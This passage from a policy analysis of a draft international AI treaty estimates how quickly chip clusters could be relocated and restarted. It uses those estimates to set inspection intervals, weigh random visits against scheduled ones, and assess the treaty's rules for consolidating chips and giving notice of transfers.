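Even in the slow case, the owner can prepare the shell while the old cluster is still running. The racks then leave the old site only about 46 days before the restart, so a check every 90 days is again too infrequent.

| Type of move | Shutdown to restart | Interval between checks must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped hall, fastest case | 22 days | 15 days |
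| Equipped hall, middle case | 35 days | 28 days |
| New site prepared before the shutdown | 46 days | 39 days |
| Powered shell, shutdown on the day of the decision | About 210 days | About 200 days |

These limits leave other governments no time to respond. If they want two weeks for diplomacy before the restart, the limit for the middle case of an equipped hall falls from 28 days to 14. In the fastest case, it falls to one day, which in practice requires continuous monitoring.

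Cameras that raise an alarm within a day make the condition much easier to meet. With a week for confirmation, the total is at most eight days, well below the shortest relocation time. Scher and Thiergart recommend continuous monitoring if routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used.

Confirmation could take longer than a week at a suspected secret site. The draft treaty gives inspectors access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. This is less of a problem at declared sites, where states accept continuous monitoring in advance.

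Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. Owners who know the schedule could remove evidence before inspectors arrive, so Rehman wants random visits or very short notice. This matters most for small quantities of hardware, because nobody could bring 695 missing racks back overnight.

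Random visits can leave long gaps by chance. If they come every 14 days on average, the probability that none falls within a particular 28-day period is about 14 percent. Random visits work best as an addition to cameras or a fixed maximum interval between visits.

The relevant deadline also depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. According to notes on a closely related draft, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. At the same speed per chip, all 50,040 accelerators would need less than six hours, and the first tenth of the cluster would need a little over two days. A run the size of Grok 4, about 500 times the limit, would take the whole cluster up to four months.

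| What the agreement should prevent | Time from shutdown, with an equipped hall |
|---|---|
| The chips leaving a known target | 3 to 8 days |
| A training run above the draft's limit | About 16 days |
| The full cluster restarting | About 35 days |
| A finished training run the size of Grok 4 | Up to 5 months |

An agreement to keep sites exposed therefore needs much faster checks than one to prevent a new frontier model. With monthly inspections, inspectors could arrive to find a building already empty, though there would still be months to act to prevent a new model.

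Governments could also make relocation slower. If states had to declare empty halls with power and liquid cooling, inspectors could watch the places where a cluster could restart soonest. Without such a hall, the fastest move to a powered shell takes about 103 days, only about six days longer than the 97 needed for a quarterly check and a week of confirmation. States would also have to declare halls that were still being fitted out. Even so, the extra delay is a good reason to watch large buildings as well as chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend.

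### Moving chips into monitored sites

An agreement may itself require owners to move their chips. The draft treaty requires states to put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. States would have 120 days to find, list and gather the chips. Large data centers could usually stay where they are, while clusters equivalent to fewer than 1,000 H100s would move into shared facilities. Owners could keep using their chips remotely for permitted work.

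The 120 days are enough to get the chips running in monitored facilities only if those facilities already have suitable space. Adding power and cooling takes about seven months in the middle case, even in a powered shell. But inspectors can also monitor chips that are switched off, so states could meet the deadline by storing them. Owners would lose the use of the chips until space was ready.

Packing shouldn't be the main obstacle. At the rate estimated for eight-accelerator servers, 200 workers can pack about 5,000 accelerators a day, or 300,000 in 60 days. Small clusters would take longer because the crews would have to travel between them. Finding the chips may be harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is unclear how easily authorities could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and that clusters of fewer than 100 may be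 quite difficult to find.

The draft also discusses a staged schedule, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for sites above 10,000. Ten days is realistic only because the largest sites would stay in place. Moving 200,000 accelerators takes about 35 days, even with four times the usual crews and an equipped hall at the destination.

Gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to watch and, if a state breaks the agreement, easier to disable. It therefore keeps them exposed, as deterrence by sabotage requires. But the draft leaves the chips intact, so a state that withdrew could use them quickly. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would also lose the chips' permitted uses. The draft relies on tracking and enforcement instead.

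Once the chips are in place, states must give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. This speeds up confirmation, because an unannounced departure is a violation whatever the chips are for. The one exception is that in an emergency, an owner can move chips for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. A state that feared an attack could claim this exception for its largest cluster, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe the claim while the chips were still in transit.
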